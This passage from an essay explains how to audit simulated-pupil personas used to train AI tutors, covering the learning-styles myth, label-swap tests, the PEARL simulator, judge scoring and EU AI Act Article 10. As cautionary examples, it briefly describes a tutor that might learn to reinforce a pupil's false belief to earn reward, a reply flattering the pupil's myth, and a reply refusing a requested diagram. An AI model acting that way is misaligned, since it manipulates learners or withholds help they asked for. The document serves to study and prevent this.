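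For the retraining check, the developer trains the tutor again from the same starting model, using the corrected personas, and repeats the label swap. In the invented results given earlier, the gap between "visual" and "auditory" pupils was 17 percentage points in the starting model and 65 in the trained agent, so correcting the personas should bring it back to about 17. With 400 independent replies per label from each model, the difference between the starting and retrained models' gaps has a margin of error of about 10 points. A gap of 19 after retraining would pass, and a gap of 40 would clearly fail.

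The developer should also check that the retrained tutor still draws a diagram when a pupil simply asks for one. If it did so 94% of the time before the correction and does so only 60% of the time now, it has learned to ignore pupils' requests.

### PEARL and its five profile fields

A published pupil simulator already separates what a pupil knows from how the pupil behaves. It comes from *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a mathematics tutor that asks guiding questions. For each problem, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge needed, and the simulator tracks which ones the pupil has mastered. A separate profile describes the pupil's activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express ideas, and attention. Before each reply, the simulator plans what the pupil will do, such as attempt an answer, ask for help or go off topic.

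The formula that updates the pupil's mastery uses the problem, the conversation, the current mastery, the tutor's message and the pupil's reply. It doesn't use the profile, so no profile field directly gives a bonus to a favored kind of teaching. The profile can still affect learning through the pupil's replies, which seems realistic, since a pupil who answers a question about fractions by talking about lunch probably hasn't learned much from it.

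There is little evidence for the five fields, which Chang and colleagues introduce without citing a source. They add up the five scores to give each simulated pupil an overall ability level, and find that pupils with higher levels answer more accurately. This result confirms that the simulator follows its instructions. But adding up the scores also means that a talkative pupil counts as more able than a quiet one who understands just as much.

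In another test, experts tried to tell real pupils' replies from simulated ones in 1,000 tutoring situations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experts were right 61.8% of the time with PEARL's simulator, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for two older ones. PEARL's simulated pupils became frustrated or disengaged in 2.9% of their turns, while those in the older simulators never did. These improvements in realism are modest, and they don't show that real pupils have five stable attributes of this kind.

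On this evidence, all five fields are untested as claims about real pupils. Research on attention or perseverance might support some of them, but the developer would have to find it and check that it uses the words in the same sense. The developer could also estimate pupils' habits from their records, as StudentSim does.

The fields contain no matching rule, but the judge could introduce one. It reads the pupil's profile and rewards the tutor for adjusting its questions to the pupil's responses, ability and demonstrated understanding. Adjusting to demonstrated understanding is sensible, but the judge might also reward special treatment for a pupil whose profile says "low perseverance", even if that pupil never gives up. An auditor could test this by swapping the profiles and having the judge score the same conversations again. If the adaptation scores change, the judge is responding to the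 labels.

PEARL also offers a model for the retraining check. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the tutor in the same way, one on dialogues from an older simulator and one on dialogues from their own. The first averaged 79.4 out of 100 and the second 81.5. They also tested the finished tutor with the two older simulators, and it beat its starting model by 11.0 and 14.9 points. Fine-tuning two copies could also compare training with and without the profile fields, but they don't report doing this. All these scores come from the judge that supplied the reward, and they didn't test the tutor with real pupils.

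### When users believe the myth

Many pupils like Mia may think they are visual learners, but her new description leaves this belief out. Since most of the teachers surveyed believe in matching teaching to learning styles, plenty of children will have heard about learning styles at school. A simulator in which nobody mentions them would be less accurate than one in which a few pupils believe in them.

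The developer can keep the belief by adding: "A teacher told Mia that she is a visual learner, and she mentions this when she is stuck." The belief affects what Mia says and asks for, but should not be part of the update rule. The share of personas who mention a learning style should be based on real conversations. If 3 in 100 pupils mention one, a library in which a third of the personas do would give the tutor far too much practice with it.

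A learner who believes a false learning-style label might get a real benefit from a matching lesson through the placebo effect described earlier, and the corrected update rule ignores this benefit. But the finding comes from a single experiment, and a tutor rewarded for the effect could learn to strengthen the belief to increase the benefit.

The developer should therefore leave the effect out of the simulator unless further experiments confirm it, and even then should not reward the tutor for producing it.

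The judge needs two separate marks, one for respecting the pupil's preference and one for not confirming the myth. Suppose a pupil says she is a visual learner and asks for a picture:

| Tutor's reply | Respects the preference? | Avoids confirming the myth? |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a diagram and uses it to explain why the pieces must be the same size | Yes | Yes |
| Draws a diagram and says that visual learners like her need one | Yes | No |
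| Refuses to draw anything and says that learning styles are a myth | No | Yes |

If the judge adds the two marks, the second and third replies each earn half the credit. Multiplying the marks gives both replies zero, so the tutor can't make up for a lecture by being accurate or for flattery by including a diagram.

The first reply doesn't correct the pupil's belief. Richter and colleagues would have counted a similar omission as an error in their test with teachers' questions, which makes sense for a teacher planning lessons for a whole class. A ten-year-old working on a fractions problem doesn't need the correction. But if she asks directly whether she is a visual learner, the tutor should tell her that she may well like pictures, but good studies haven't found that people learn more when lessons match such a preference.

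Some people would go further and let users have whatever format they like, regardless of the evidence. An adult who pays for a language tutor doesn't have to justify wanting pictures, and people who enjoy their lessons may keep going for longer. This argument is strong when the formats work about equally well, because users then lose nothing by choosing. It is weaker when the format is part of the skill, as it is for Mia, who has to learn to write out the steps of a calculation even if she would rather look at a picture of a pizza.

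A reasonable default is to offer every pupil a choice of format and still include the practice the subject requires. The tutor doesn't need a label to do this, since it can ask any pupil whether a diagram would help.

### A one-page audit record

A record for each field lets another person check the decision later. Here is one for Mia's original label, with invented test results:

| Entry | Record |
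|---|---|
| Field | Learning style: "visual learner, needs pictures" |
| Definition | Likes pictures; belongs to a visual type; learns more from pictures than from words |
| Source | Developer: none. Auditor: experiments on matching lessons to learning styles |
| Existence | Supported for the preference; mixed for the type |
| Stability | Mixed |
| Measurement | Mixed |
| Prediction | Mixed |
| Matching rule | Contradicted |
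| Route into training | Simulator's update rule; judge's criterion on learning styles |
| Test results | False bonus: 0.15 before correction, 0.01 after. Label-swap gap: 65 points before, 19 after, 17 in the starting model |
| Decision | Keep the belief in 3% of pupils; rewrite the requests as behavior; remove the type and the matching rule |
| Reviewer | Name, date, and any part the reviewer had in writing the personas |

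The route into training is easy to leave out, but without it nobody knows which parts of the system to change. The source entry should distinguish "none found" from "nobody looked". The reviewer should preferably not be the personas' author, who knows what each label was meant to convey and may not notice how others would read it.

Batzner and colleagues developed their checklist from a review of 63 persona studies. It covers different topics: application, population, data source, ecological validity (how closely an experiment resembles real use), reproducibility and generalizability. Of the studies reviewed, 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population", and 60% used artificial settings unlikely to reflect how people normally talk to language models.

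The checklist's nearest item to construct validity covers whether personas rest on empirical evidence, such as social science or user data, and an invalid construct could meet it. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 pupils, finds that 30% call themselves visual learners, and gives 30% of the simulated pupils that label. The personas rest on real data and represent the pupils' answers accurately, but the matching rule is still false. The audit record has the opposite gap. It doesn't cover which population the personas represent or whether anyone can reproduce them, so a developer would do well to complete both the checklist and the audit record.

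*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a system that lets designers interview simulated customers and trace their statements to sources. At each turn, the system retrieves real customers' comments from social media and other channels, limits the answer to what they support, and links claims to the original comments. If it finds too little evidence, it declines to answer. Truss also proposes a "Persona Provenance Card" that lists where the data came from, which language model the system uses, how many people and messages each persona is based on, and which topics lack evidence.

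Fourteen industry experts valued the links and the admissions of ignorance, but the study didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Links would also improve the audit record, since each line about Mia could point to the lessons it came from. However, the linked source has to support the specific claim being made. A thousand comments from self-described visual learners, for example, are no evidence that matching teaching to learning styles works, though they are good evidence that people believe in those styles.

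Truss argues that designers should build and communicate validity rather than treat it as a yes-or-no question, and that the main danger is hidden limitations rather than inaccuracy. This is reasonable when a designer can read the card before deciding how far to trust an answer. But an agent in training learns from the simulated user's behavior regardless of what is on the card, so inaccuracy matters more in training.

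### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require part of this documentation for some systems. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A developer covered by the rule would have to state what a field such as "visual learner" is supposed to measure, much as the audit record's definition entry does.

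Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It doesn't mention construct validity or explicitly require evidence for each assumption, but a regulator could argue that dialogues built on a contradicted matching rule don't meet its requirements. The article makes no exception for synthetic data, so it seems to cover saved conversations with simulated users. It is less clear whether it covers conversations that exist only briefly during reinforcement learning.

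Many AI tutors will probably fall outside these rules. The Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the second use as covering only evaluations that count towards a final decision, such as a grade. They exclude tutoring systems that give personalized feedback and systems that adjust the difficulty of the material. But they include a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide on grades, and a tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes.

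This boundary could still move, because the guidelines are a draft and courts may interpret the Act differently. The Act's wording, as reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, includes evaluations whose results "are used to steer the learning process", which sounds a lot like what an adaptive tutor does.

The draft also mentions learning styles twice without warning that the evidence for them is poor. In one example, a learning companion adapts to the "learning styles" of students with conditions such as dyslexia or autism. The European Commission places this companion outside the high-risk category. In the other example, software recommends special education placements, partly from psychologists' reports on students' learning styles. This software is high-risk, so Article 10 would require its developer to explain what the learning-style data are supposed to measure.

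None of these duties applies to educational systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses in education and the other listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, so developers still have no official European standard for meeting the duties on data.
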